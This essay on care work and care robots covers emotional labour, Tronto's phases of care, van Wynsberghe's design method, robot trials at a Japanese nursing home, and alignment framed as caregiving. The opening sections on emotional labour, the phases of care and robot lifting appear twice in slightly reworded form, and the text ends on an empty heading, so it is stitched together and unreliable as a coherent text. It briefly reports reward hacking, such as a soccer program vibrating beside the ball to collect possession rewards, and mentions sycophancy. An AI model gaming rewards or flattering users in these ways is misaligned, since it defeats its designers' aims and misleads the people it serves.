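# Which parts of care should AI systems be permitted to take over?

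## What care work involves and what alignment means in it

Care work is the daily help that people need when age, illness or disability stops them from managing alone. It includes lifting someone out of bed, washing them, watching for falls, handing out medicines, writing up notes, keeping them company and calming them when they are frightened. Care workers do it for a wage in private homes, nursing homes and hospitals, while relatives do it unpaid. The word "carer" covers both groups, and "care recipient" means the person they help.

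Machines now do some of each of these things. A care robot, in the broad sense common in Japan, is a machine that senses, decides and acts to help a care recipient or a care worker, so a bed sensor counts as well as a lifting arm. Companion systems are robots, devices or chatbots whose main purpose is to keep someone company. The usual argument for all of them is that there are too few care workers. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) reports that in 2018 Japan's government expected to be 370,000 care workers short by 2025 and had already put more than $300 million into care-robot research.

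A shortage of care workers explains why a government wants machines, but which parts of the work to give them depends on what the work involves, including parts that never appear in a job description.

### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study centred on flight attendants. It means managing one's own feelings, and another person's, as part of a paid job. *Emotional Labor around the World* (d'Oliveira-Martins, 2014), an interview with Hochschild, describes it as the work of summoning or suppressing feeling until one has "the right feeling for the job". An airline sells a sense of being welcome along with the seat, and the attendant has to produce it. She can do this by surface acting, changing only her face and voice, or by deep acting, working on the feeling itself until the display is real. Either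 way, the employer sets what Hochschild called feeling rules. The attendants often described their smiles as on them but not of them, and had trouble coming down from the artificial elation after work, as The Conversation's *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong* recounts. People have since stretched the term to cover almost any burden that falls mainly on women, as The Society Pages describes, but the narrow sense, tied to a wage, is the one that matters for care.

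In a nursing home, noticing that someone is frightened and settling them is part of doing the job properly, whereas a flight attendant's warm manner is an extra on top of the transport. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin, 2024) reviews interview studies in which aides and nurses named their relationships with clients as the most rewarding part of the work. They complained about whatever got in the way of those relationships: a lack of support from the employer when a client died, quarrels with families, and patients who treated them like maids.

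Johnson (2015), in *The business of care*, examined how an employer can use that satisfaction. She studied a private residential home in the south of England, where she read the brochures and training manuals, openly joined the week-long induction as a recruit, and interviewed six new and six experienced carers. The company's handbook told recruits that they were "born to care", and in a video the chief executive promised them a "second paycheque" of hugs from residents and thanks from families. Their pay was £234 for a 35-hour week, when the national median was £506, yet eleven of the twelve carers thought it reasonable. Several said they would expect more if they had a qualification or medical training. They would expect more for almost anything except the emotional part of the work, which they saw as simply who they were. One carer came in unpaid in her own time, and one cried all day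 when a resident died. When residents kicked or insulted them, the carers tried to let it go, and the induction had dealt mostly with how they should manage their own reactions.

The attachment also worked against the company, because the three carers closest to residents were readier than the others to criticise Oakwood for telling staff to get residents up quickly and for cutting the time they could spend with each one. Twelve interviews in one expensive home, where Johnson had once worked, can't establish how common this is, but they do show the mechanism clearly. A worker who finds her reward in residents' affection bargains less over money, but she may fight harder for them than any other member of staff.

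Liedo and her co-authors distinguish two ways of exploiting emotional labour, where exploitation means benefiting from someone's work to the detriment of her interests. In the first, the care worker has no time for real relationships, which can happen when the rota is chaotic, and so, like the flight attendant, she is paid to act warmly. In the second, the relationships are real, and the employer profits from them while her pay and standing stay low. Oakwood looks mostly like the second, but it moved closer to the first whenever it was short of staff.

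### The phases of care

Emotional labour describes the work from the worker's side. The political theorist Joan Tronto developed the field's most widely used account of the whole activity, which includes people who never touch a care recipient. She and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) divides care into four phases and attaches a moral quality to each. In 2013 Tronto added a fifth phase, "caring with", which concerns how a society shares out the work. The last column uses the invented example of a nursing home resident who has stopped drinking enough.

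| Phase | What happens | Value | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness | A care worker sees that the resident's glass is still full at noon |
| Caring for | Someone accepts responsibility for it | Responsibility | The shift leader makes it one person's job to get her drinking |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence | The care worker brings tea, which she prefers, and steadies the cup |
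| Care-receiving | The recipient responds, and the carer checks whether the need is met | Responsiveness | She drinks half, and explains that she is avoiding trips to the toilet |
| Caring with | Citizens share care duties fairly | Trust and solidarity | Voters and officials settle how many people work that shift, and for what pay |

As in the last entry of the care-receiving row, checking how the care went usually reveals another need, and the process starts over.

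Different people can carry out different phases of care, and Tronto warns that those who hold the budget may see the need too narrowly and allocate too little. Machines make such splits more common, because a machine generally takes over one phase or part of one. A motion sensor does some of the noticing and a robot arm does some of the caregiving. If the sensor raises an alarm and nobody is on the corridor to answer it, the home has paid for attentiveness, but nobody has taken responsibility for meeting the need.

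Tronto doesn't make feeling a condition of care, so on her view a machine's lack of feeling doesn't rule it out, though people often raise that objection first. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* (Ley, 2023) reports her saying that a nurse isn't moved by every patient. Poor attention, clumsy work, failure to respond to the person, or the lack of anyone who answers for the result would count against a machine. The carers at Oakwood disagreed about feeling, and one told Johnson that if you don't feel emotional you aren't a carer.

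### Judging a robot by the practice it enters

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's scheme into a method for assessing robots. She started from value-sensitive design, in which engineers treat moral values as requirements from the beginning. That approach doesn't specify which values to use, and she chose the four that go with Tronto's first four phases. In her method, care-centred value-sensitive design, a researcher first observes how people do a task without a robot, and works out how the values show up in it and who is responsible for what. The researcher then describes the robot, analyses the same task with the robot in place, compares the two analyses and makes recommendations. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) insists that the first analysis show the practice as it is, including its faults, because otherwise nobody could tell whether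 a robot would improve it.

Van Wynsberghe's standard example is lifting. As transport, lifting means raising a patient from the bed at a safe angle and speed and setting them down in a wheelchair. According to *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015), the nurse also makes eye contact, talks, and checks the patient's physical and neurological state during the lift, while the patient, who is in no position to resist, learns whether the nurse can be trusted. That trust helps later, when the nurse needs an honest account of symptoms or wants the patient to take a medicine.

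Van Wynsberghe's slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, apply the method to three machines for lifting patients. With an ordinary mechanical hoist, the nurse stands by watching the remote control, and the patient hangs too high for eye contact. With RI-MAN, an autonomous lifting robot from Japan's Riken institute, human touch disappears, and any trust the patient forms is in the robot. With HAL, a powered exoskeleton from the company Cyberdyne, the nurse does the lifting herself while the suit she wears takes the weight, so she keeps contact with the patient. Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL for hospitals and nursing homes but is open to RI-MAN in private homes.

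The hoist is the most instructive of the three. It is standard equipment that nobody thinks of as a robot, yet it already breaks the contact that people fear robots will break. In most facilities, it is therefore fairer to compare a new lifting robot with a hoist used on a hurried shift than with an unhurried nurse strong enough to lift by hand.

Some people don't want the human contact that comes with being lifted. They see lifting as just a way of getting to the chair, and would rather have a machine do it than a sympathetic stranger. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both this view and the wish for human contact reasonable, and would generally let the care recipient decide. But they caution that a nursing home can't honour every preference, and that economic pressure to replace staff could leave the human option open in theory only. The second problem seems to me more serious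 in practice, because residents can choose a person only if one is on shift.

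## What care work involves and what alignment means in it

Care work is the daily help that people need when age, illness or disability stops them from managing alone. It includes lifting someone out of bed, washing them, watching for falls, handing out medicines, writing up notes, keeping them company and calming them when they are frightened. Care workers do it for a wage in private homes, nursing homes and hospitals, and relatives do it unpaid. The word "carer" covers both groups, and "care recipient" means the person they look after.

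Machines now do some of each of these things. A care robot, in the broad sense common in Japan, is a machine that senses, decides and acts to help a care recipient or a care worker, so a bed sensor counts as well as a lifting arm. Companion systems are robots, devices or chatbots meant mainly to keep someone company. The usual argument for all of these machines is that there are too few care workers. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, reports that in 2018 Japan's government expected the country to be 370,000 care workers short by 2025 and had already put more than $300 million into care-robot research.

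A shortage of care workers explains why a government wants machines, but not which parts of the work it should give them. That depends on what the work consists of, some of which never appears in a job description.

### Emotional labour

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study centred on flight attendants. It means managing one's own feelings, and another person's, as part of a paid job. *Emotional Labor around the World* (d'Oliveira-Martins, 2014), an interview with Hochschild, describes it as the work of summoning or suppressing feeling until one has "the right feeling for the job". An airline sells a sense of being welcome along with the seat, and the attendant has to produce it. She can do this by surface acting, where she changes only her face and voice, or by deep acting, where she works on the feeling itself until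 the display is real. Either way, the employer sets what Hochschild called feeling rules. The attendants often described their smiles as on them but not of them, and had trouble coming down from the artificial elation after work, according to The Conversation's *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong*. People have since stretched the term to cover almost any burden that falls mainly on women, as The Society Pages describes, but the narrow sense, tied to a wage, is the one that matters for care.

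In a nursing home, noticing that someone is frightened and settling them is part of doing the job properly, whereas a flight attendant's warm manner is an extra on top of the transport. Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024), in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, add that many care workers like this emotional side of care best. In the interview studies they review, aides and nurses named their relationships with clients as the most rewarding part of the work, and complained about what got in the way of them, such as a lack of support from the employer when a client died, quarrels with families, and patients who treated them like maids.

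In *The business of care*, Johnson (2015) examined how an employer can use that satisfaction. She studied Oakwood, her name for a private residential home in the south of England. She read its brochures and training manuals, attended the week-long induction as a recruit (with everyone's knowledge), and interviewed six new and six experienced carers. The company's handbook told recruits that they were "born to care", and in a video the chief executive promised them a "second paycheque" of hugs from residents and thanks from families. Their actual pay was £234 for a 35-hour week, when the national median was £506, yet eleven of the twelve carers thought it reasonable. Several said they would expect more if they had a qualification or medical training, but they did not expect more for the emotional part of the work, which they saw as simply who they were. One came in unpaid in her own time,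 and one cried all day when a resident died. When residents kicked or insulted them, the carers tried to let it go, and the induction had dealt mostly with how they should manage their own reactions.

The attachment also worked against the company, because the three carers closest to residents were more willing than the others to criticise Oakwood for telling staff to get residents up quickly and for cutting the time they could spend with each one. Twelve interviews in one expensive home, where Johnson had once worked, can't establish how common this is, but they do show the mechanism. A worker who finds her reward in affection bargains less over pay and may also fight harder for the residents than her colleagues do.

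Liedo and colleagues distinguish two ways of exploiting emotional labour, where exploitation means benefiting from someone's work to the detriment of her interests. In the first, a chaotic rota can leave the care worker no time for real relationships, so she acts warm for a wage, as the flight attendant does. In the second, the relationships are real, and the employer profits from them while her pay and standing stay low. Oakwood looks mostly like the second, but it came closer to the first whenever it was short of staff.

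### The phases of care

Emotional labour describes the work from the worker's side. Writers on care robots mostly use the political theorist Joan Tronto's work to describe the whole activity, including the part done by people who never touch a care recipient. She and Berenice Fisher defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) divides care into four phases and pairs each with a moral quality. Her 2013 book *Caring Democracy* had already added a fifth, "caring with", which concerns how a society shares out the work. The last column of the table below follows an invented case, a nursing home resident who has stopped drinking enough.

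| Phase | What happens | Value | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness | A care worker sees that the resident's glass is still full at noon |
| Caring for | Someone accepts responsibility for it | Responsibility | The shift leader makes it one person's job to get her drinking |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence | The care worker brings tea, which she prefers, and steadies the cup |
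| Care-receiving | The recipient responds, and the carer checks whether the care worked | Responsiveness | She drinks half, and explains that she is avoiding trips to the toilet |
| Caring with | Citizens share care duties fairly | Trust and solidarity | Voters and officials settle how many people work that shift, and for what pay |

Different people can carry out different phases of care, and Tronto warns that those who hold the budget may see the need too narrowly and allocate too little. Machines make this division more common because each one generally takes over a single phase or part of one. A motion sensor does some of the noticing, for example, and a robot arm does some of the care-giving. If the sensor raises an alarm and nobody is on the corridor to answer it, the need is detected but nobody takes responsibility for meeting it.

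The scheme also bears on the common objection that a machine can't care because it feels nothing. Tronto doesn't make feeling a condition of care. In *Care Ethics and the Future of Work*, Ley (2023) reports her saying that a nurse isn't moved by every patient. Some of the carers at Oakwood disagreed, and one told Johnson that anyone who doesn't feel emotional isn't a carer. On Tronto's view, a machine's lack of feeling doesn't rule it out, but poor attention, clumsy work, failure to respond to the person, or the lack of anyone who answers for the result would count against it.

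### Judging a robot by the practice it enters

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's scheme into a method for assessing robots. She started from value-sensitive design, in which engineers treat moral values as requirements from the beginning. That approach doesn't specify which values to use, so she took the four that go with Tronto's first four phases. In her method, care-centred value-sensitive design, a researcher first watches how people do a task without a robot, and works out how the values show up in it and who is responsible for what. The researcher then describes the robot, analyses the same task with the robot in place, compares the two analyses, and makes recommendations. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, van Wynsberghe (2016) insists that the first analysis show the practice as it is, including its faults, because otherwise no one can tell whether a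 robot would improve it.

Van Wynsberghe's standard example is lifting. Described as transport, it means raising a patient from the bed at a safe angle and speed and setting them down in a wheelchair. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) lists what else happens during the lift. The nurse makes eye contact, talks, and checks the patient's physical and neurological state. The patient, who is vulnerable at that moment, learns whether to trust the nurse. That trust matters later, when the nurse needs an honest account of symptoms or wants the patient to take a medicine.

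Van Wynsberghe's slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, apply the method to three machines for lifting patients. With an ordinary mechanical hoist, the nurse stands by and watches the remote control, while the patient hangs too high for eye contact. With RI-MAN, an autonomous lifting robot from Japan's Riken institute, human touch disappears, and any trust the patient forms is in the robot. With HAL, a powered exoskeleton from the company Cyberdyne, the nurse does the lifting herself while the suit takes the weight, so she keeps contact with the patient. Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL for hospitals and nursing homes but allows that RI-MAN could be used in private homes.

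The hoist is the most instructive of the three. Few people would think of it as a robot, but it already breaks the contact that people fear robots will break. So in most care settings, the fair comparison for a new lifting robot is a hoist used by hurried staff, not an unhurried nurse strong enough to lift patients by hand.

Some people don't want the contact. They see lifting only as a way of getting to the chair, and would rather have a machine do it than a sympathetic stranger. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept both views as reasonable and would generally let the care recipient decide, with two reservations. A nursing home can't honour every individual preference, and economic pressure to replace staff could leave human help available only in theory. The second problem is probably more serious in practice, because care recipients can't choose a person if nobody is on shift.

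The method doesn't cover some of the people who most need care. Van Wynsberghe holds that a care practice requires the recipient to take part intentionally, and she accepts that an infant or a patient in a coma can't do so, though both need and deserve care. Read strictly, this requirement would also exclude many people with advanced dementia, who are among the people for whom companies build care robots. Tronto's condition is less strict, since she considers care complete when it meets the need, whether or not the patient can say so. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), an engineering thesis from Delft, also finds a practical gap, and still describes the method as a theoretical model short of practical tools.

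### A good robot in a bad job

Van Wynsberghe's best-known design is the "wee-bot", a robot that nobody has built. On children's cancer wards, nurses collect urine so that the laboratory can test it for toxins left by chemotherapy. The toxins pass through skin, but nurses often collect the samples without protective clothing because they have no time to put it on. The robot would travel to the patient's room and wait for the nurse to confirm that she is there. It would take the sample from the toilet or waste bin, never from the patient's body, and bring it out to her. She would then choose whether to send the robot to the laboratory or have it run the test itself.

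The design separates the practical goal of urine collection, which is to get a sample to test, from the care that is part of the activity itself, which is the nurse's attention to the child and her responsibility for the result. When a nurse lifts a patient, the practical task and the care happen in the same movement. In urine collection they can be separated, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that a robot may take over the practical task as long as the nurse keeps the attention and responsibility.

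Liedo and colleagues agree that the robot would help, but object that it would leave in place what Tronto calls "privileged irresponsibility", the ability of some people to excuse themselves from care by pointing to other contributions they have made. Tronto's example is the mid-century American husband who did no caring because he brought home a salary. The same thing happens between countries. Hochschild interviewed Filipina nannies in California who had hired nannies for the children they left in Manila, and she has traced similar chains among workers who care for old people.

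By this argument, nurses handle toxic urine without protection because the hospital has too few of them and relies on their commitment to patients. The wee-bot removes that one result of understaffing, but the understaffing remains and will produce others. Meanwhile, the hospital can point to the robot as proof that it has looked after its nurses, which makes it easier to put off hiring. The nurses may even gain a new task, reassuring children about the machine. Something similar has already happened in a Japanese nursing home, where the anthropologist James Wright found that staff had to manage the jealousies and anxieties that a robotic seal stirred up in residents.

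The three philosophers claim that an assessment confined to one robot in one task can be favourable even if the job around it gets no better, and this seems right. They don't ask for the robot to be taken away, so it is no objection that nobody would take away gloves and hoists, which also make a bad job more bearable and might also delay reform. Whether employers actually use robots as an excuse to delay reform is an empirical question, and the wee-bot is imaginary, so it isn't evidence either way.

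They assumed that robots were unlikely to manage emotional labour any time soon, if ever, so staff would continue to do it. That premise is now much weaker, because chatbots can hold long and sympathetic conversations. Their argument still holds and is arguably stronger, since an employer who can buy reassurance from a machine has one more reason not to hire. Ley anticipated this in a study mainly about warehouses. She argues that while machines could do only certain things, people could act as though technical limits settled what robots should do, but as those limits recede, someone has to decide.

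### Alignment as a kind of care

Deciding what an AI system may do in care also means deciding what it should aim at. AI researchers call this the problem of alignment, which concerns how far a system pursues what the people it serves want and what is good for them. In care, what people want often differs from what is good for them.

Christian, who writes about the human side of computer science, argues that the methods for aligning AI have moved step by step towards something like a caregiving relationship. He starts with reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function R(s, a) that scores action a in situation s. By trial and error, the system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The designer is like a boss who sets incentives, and the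 system is like a subordinate who follows them. The system can therefore earn rewards without doing what the designer wanted. A soccer program that earned a fraction of a goal for taking possession learned to vibrate next to the ball. Likewise, when the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, she started force-feeding him water.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches what a person does, infers the reward function that would explain it, and adopts that as its own goal. Stanford researchers used this approach to teach a model helicopter stunts by learning from human pilots. Christian compares it to an apprenticeship, and to eighteen-month-old children opening a closed door for an adult who walks up to it with full hands. The approach is closer to care because the stronger party takes on the weaker party's goals.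 However, the system needs a demonstration of the task, and a man who can't stand up is unable to show it how to stand.

With the third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people only need to recognise what they want. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made in about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. Developers then had crowd workers compare pairs of written answers, and trained chatbots to produce answers that such raters would prefer. Christian points out that the system then no longer adopts the user's own aims, but gives the response that a focus group would approve of.

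Christian doesn't claim that the three methods amount to care. A good carer tries to make herself less necessary where she can, and none of the methods aims at that. She also sometimes refuses to help, whereas a system that infers goals from behaviour would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. Christian offers several grounds on which a carer might override a wish: the carer's own goals, the gratitude of the person's future self, the person's higher aims, or some objective idea of what is good for them. Most of his examples are of parents stopping children, and the analogy weakens when the person is an adult who understands the choice. If a woman of eighty-five knows what her tablets are for and refuses them for a bad reason, her future gratitude doesn't entitle anyone to force them on her.

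In *Designing robots with care* (University of Twente), Van Wynsberghe asked what a robot that dispenses drugs should do when a patient refuses them. She worried that the robot couldn't persuade the patient. A present-day system can try, and the harder question is how far it should go in persuading them.

### The skipped tablets

Christian's account mostly concerns one machine and one user, but care nearly always involves more parties. A principal is a party whose instructions or interests a system should serve, and a bedside device in a nursing home may have four: the resident, the daughter who set it up, the home and the vendor. Suppose the device reminds the resident to take her tablets, and one evening she doesn't take them and asks it not to tell her daughter.

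Each of Christian's methods would produce a different response. A device rewarded for every tablet she swallowed would nag her, and would report her if that got her to take them. One that learned from her behaviour would infer that she wants to avoid the tablets and help her do so. One that learned from raters would do whatever those strangers found most acceptable, which might be gently promising to keep her secret or gently refusing to.

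Computer scientists have a formal version of this difficulty called an assistance game, in which a robot acts for a human whose goals it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to N humans with different goals and shows that impossibility theorems from voting theory then apply. The people may benefit from acting strategically, which makes their real goals harder to learn. In one version that the paper analyses, the humans first reveal their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. A later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020), states that no system can match everyone's preferences perfectly when they differ, and that each person has a reason to misstate theirs. For example, once the resident learns that the device reports missed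 doses, she can easily drop the tablets into a tissue unnoticed and say that she took them.

Adding up payoffs is also the wrong way to settle her request, because the device would then tell the daughter whenever her worry outweighed her mother's wish for privacy. The mother's claim is that the information is hers to give out, and someone else's strong feelings don't weaken that claim.

Older people do guard such information. *Can You Keep a Secret?* describes how older adults with cognitive decline, many of them apparently in denial about it, carefully chose what each relative knew.

 

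Relatives often want to see more, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2025) acknowledges that openness helps them coordinate. The older adults still resisted it, because deciding who knew what was one of the things they could still control.

Paid carers have a stake too. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of a proposed monitoring system, carers described mediating between older clients and their families, and one said that clients sometimes listen to the carer more than to their relatives. A device that reports directly to a client's daughter bypasses the carer, who is best placed to ask why the client hasn't taken her tablets. The daughter may also ask a chatbot questions without her mother present. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests models in that situation for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In its eldercare cases, a model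 in the role of physician advises an adult child based only on a case description and the child's messages.

The device's response should depend on facts missing from the request: whether the tablet is a vitamin or a blood thinner, whether the resident understands the risk, and what she agreed to when the device arrived. Under a defensible arrangement, she would know from the outset who learns what, and the device would never promise her secrecy it won't keep. It would raise a missed dose with her first and, if the danger were serious, tell a nurse before a relative, though someone other than the resident would still be defining "serious".

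### Four questions to ask of a machine in care

The first question is whether the machine deceives anyone. Deception here means causing or exploiting a false belief, mainly the belief that a machine is alive, is a person or has feelings. Much of the debate about this has been over Paro, a robotic seal, but a plain bedside device also deceives if it agrees to keep a secret and then sends the record to the vendor.

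Dependence is different from use. People rely on glasses and wheelchairs without harm. Reliance becomes dependence when the person suffers because the system fails or someone takes it away, or when it replaces their own abilities or their ties to other people.

It also matters who consented to the machine, what they agreed to, and whether they could have refused. A person has capacity for a particular decision if they can understand it, weigh it and communicate a choice. If they can't, someone else may give proxy consent, often a relative with worries of their own. This problem is sharpest with sensors in the bedrooms of people with dementia.

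The last question is what happens to carers' work. Suppose a lifting robot saves a care worker ten minutes each morning. She might spend them talking to the resident or resting. Her employer might instead add another resident to her round. This is work intensification, which means more tasks, people or emotional demands in the same paid hours. The robot is the same in both cases, so we have to look at the rota to see how it affects her work.

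## Three robots in one Japanese nursing home

For *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright (2023) studied how robots affected care workers' shifts by observing the shifts before, during and after robot trials. He did this over seven months in a nursing home he calls Sakura, in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo. The home ran six-week trials of three robots, and the manager kept none of them. Hug lifts people, Paro is a furry robot seal, and Pepper is a small humanoid that led exercise sessions.

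Wright had also spent three months with engineers at AIST, the national research institute that ran the Japanese government's large Robot Care Project. In the Tech Won't Save Us podcast interview *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, he recalls knowing of only one visit the engineers made to a care home in those months. They saw care as a series of separate actions, such as moving a body from one place to another or speaking a sentence, and tried to work out how a machine could do each one. Wright calls this view "algorithmic care". The engineers had their own doubts, and Marshall's (2023) review of the book quotes one who wasn't sure that robots were a practical solution.

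Sakura had 37 care staff and 80 residents, according to a 2019 article by Wright. The residents' average age was 89. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Most of the staff were older women, and a few were men who had lost factory jobs. The days followed a fixed timetable, but the staff talked to residents throughout, even while brushing someone's teeth.

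When the trials began, the manager was keen on robots but particular about what counted as one. He told Wright that he had nothing against Kabochan, a companion robot shaped like a toy boy, but that "it's not a real robot".

### Hug

Hug seemed the easiest of the machines to justify. Sakura's staff lifted residents by hand, as many Japanese care workers still do, and over 80% of the home's staff reported back pain. Marshall notes that residents who need lifting need it eight times a day. Allison's review of the book in *Pacific Affairs* gives 400 lifts a day, which must be the total for the home.

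Hug is a heavy, boxy machine on wheels. A care worker wheels it up to a seated resident, who puts both feet on a plate, leans forward onto two soft arms that go under the armpits, and holds a pair of handles. At the press of a button, the arms pull the resident's chest forward and then up. The care worker wheels the machine to the toilet, bed or chair and presses another button to lower the resident.

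The staff disliked the lifting robot almost at once and thought it looked frightening. When they tried it on residents, a couple said it was uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The staff concluded that it was uncomfortable and therefore unsafe. They also wanted to care with their own hands. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that one staff member said the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage". Lifting was also a time for jokes and gossip, and *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) identifies this as one of the main things the robot got in the way of.

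Staff couldn't leave Hug in a corridor or bedroom, because a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake. They had to fetch it for each lift and put it away afterwards, and it was so bulky that it could block a hallway.

Another home has had much more success with Hug. For *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022), observers followed care workers through their day shifts and timed their tasks. In a home that had just received Hug, a transfer took 4.6 minutes on average in the second week and 3.0 minutes in the fifth. In a home that had used it for more than two years, a transfer took 1.5 minutes, and staff used the machine for 60 out of every 62 transfers. They kept it in the corridor, and preparing it and cleaning it each took less than half a minute.

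These figures come from two residents in the new home and three in the experienced one. The experienced home may also have suited Hug from the start, since homes that disliked the machine would have stopped using it. Still, Sakura's staff judged Hug during the weeks when it is slowest, and the difference in speed matters at Sakura's scale. At 4.6 minutes each, 400 lifts would take about 31 hours of staff time a day, compared with ten hours at 1.5 minutes each.

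According to Japan-Zentrum's *New publication on robots in eldercare (Gabriele Vogt)* (2025), the political scientist Gabriele Vogt expects care workers to resist robots even if the machines become cheaper and more efficient, because the workers fear for the core of their profession. Her expectation fits Sakura, but not the home where staff used Hug for nearly every transfer.

### Paro

Paro is a robot seal pup with soft fake fur and a warm body. It learns to respond to a name, and it cries and wiggles its tail when someone strokes it. Staff liked it because they could give it to a resident and get on with something else.

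This worked for a few days. Then one man found the zip underneath and kept trying to take the skin off, so the staff moved Paro to a table he couldn't reach. A woman began putting the seal on her lap, wheeling herself back to her room and putting it to bed. She talked to it and often cried. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. She appears to be the resident the book calls Ito, who had dementia and was fond of animals. Some staff thought Paro was really good for her, while others worried it was making her dementia worse by drawing her away from people.

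The staff decided to limit each resident's time with Paro and to supervise it throughout. This took so much effort that they often put the seal out of reach. Liedo and colleagues note that the staff also had to deal with jealousy among residents.

Paro may not save staff time. *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia* (Shoesmith et al., 2024), a small observational study of inpatient dementia care, found the seal promising but recommended one-to-one sessions with a skilled facilitator. A home that followed this advice would have to find more staff time for Paro and justify using it by its benefits to residents.

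### Pepper

Pepper, from SoftBank Robotics, is about four feet tall, with a touchscreen on its chest and wheels instead of legs. SoftBank promoted it as a robot that could read emotions, though hardly any commercial customers used that function. Sakura wanted it to lead the afternoon recreation session by playing music and demonstrating upper-body exercises.

Every day a care worker wheeled Pepper to the front of the room and explained to the residents what it was. They were interested, but they didn't really do the exercises. Those at the back couldn't see the robot properly, and its high voice was hard to hear. So a care worker stood next to it, copied its movements and repeated what it said. Pepper also broke down at times, and it needed Wi-Fi, which the home barely had. The manager had hoped it would impress people by singing the national anthem or local songs, but he couldn't choose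 them in the trial version.

The staff enjoyed having Pepper, even though a care worker had to help it lead sessions that the care worker could have led alone. Other customers were disappointed too. Tech Won't Save Us cites a figure from Wright's book that 85% of Japanese businesses didn't renew their Pepper leases in 2018.

### Looking after the robots

The engineers sometimes didn't regard setting up, moving and storing a robot as work. At Sakura, where staff were already running along corridors to answer calls, even a few minutes an hour on these tasks noticeably reduced their time with residents. The table lists the main tasks the robots added, with suggestions (not Wright's) that might reduce them.

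| Added work | What staff did at Sakura | What might reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving and storing | Fetched Hug for every lift and put it away; wheeled Pepper to the front of the room | A safe parking place near the residents, or a machine that drives itself |
| Charging, cleaning and repair | Kept the battery-powered Hug clean and in working order; restarted Pepper | More reliable machines and a technician on call, though someone would still clean them |
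| Explaining | Introduced Pepper again every day | Probably very little, where residents have dementia |
| Supervising | Stopped a man from skinning Paro; repeated Pepper's instructions | A sturdier seal and a robot that people can see and hear |
| Calming | Dealt with attachment to Paro and jealousy over it | A seal for each resident who wants one, at a much higher cost |

Better engineering would help most with the first two rows. Residents need explanations and calming because of their memory and feelings, so a more capable robot could easily create as much of that work, or more.

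The manager decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour. They were also expensive, and when the staff learned the price, they asked why the home didn't pay them better instead. Sakura was open to other technology. It had brought in iPads for record-keeping, and it later bought robot vacuum cleaners because the staff didn't want to hoover and mop the floors.

### Skill, pay and migrant workers

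Wright argues that robots displace care workers' skills more than they replace the workers. Pepper is his clearest example. Leading a recreation session takes skill in talking to people and getting them to join in, but a care worker standing next to Pepper only had to copy its arm movements. With Hug, care workers likewise steered and stored a machine instead of doing a lift that included touch and conversation.

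Wright then connects this loss of skill to pay. Robots are expensive and Japan's long-term care insurance has a limited budget, so homes could afford many robots only by spending less on staff. He suspects that robots would be workable nationwide only in much bigger homes with less skilled, worse-paid staff.

Those staff might well be migrants, even though the government had backed robots partly to avoid relying on foreign care workers. Marshall reports from the book that 213 non-Japanese people passed the exam to become certified care workers in 2017, compared with 65,000 Japanese. Language and culture are both obstacles. Japanese carers told Wright that foreigners couldn't be properly accepted in the job because they didn't know the traditional songs, and singing was a regular part of life at Sakura. But if a robot leads the singing and staff can lift residents by pressing buttons, an employer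 can hire someone who speaks little Japanese and pay her less.

Wright calls the part about scale a hypothesis, and six-week trials are too short to show any effect on wages or hiring. The loss of skill is also much easier to see with Pepper than with Hug. A guide from Yokohama Rehabilitation Center warns that staff need training and time to practise with Hug, and that someone has to assess which residents it suits. Getting a transfer down to 1.5 minutes also takes skill, though employers may not pay more for it.

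Some evidence supports the idea that technology makes it easier to employ migrants. *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (Vogt and König, 2021) cites a representative of Benesse, a large company that runs care homes, who said that digital devices can help foreign care workers fill in records in Japanese. That could be good for the workers. Whether they end up on worse terms probably depends more on immigration rules than on the devices. Some come to Japan under trade agreements that require them to take the certification exam within four years and leave if they fail, which puts them in a weak position whether or not care homes use robots.

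### Ito and the seal

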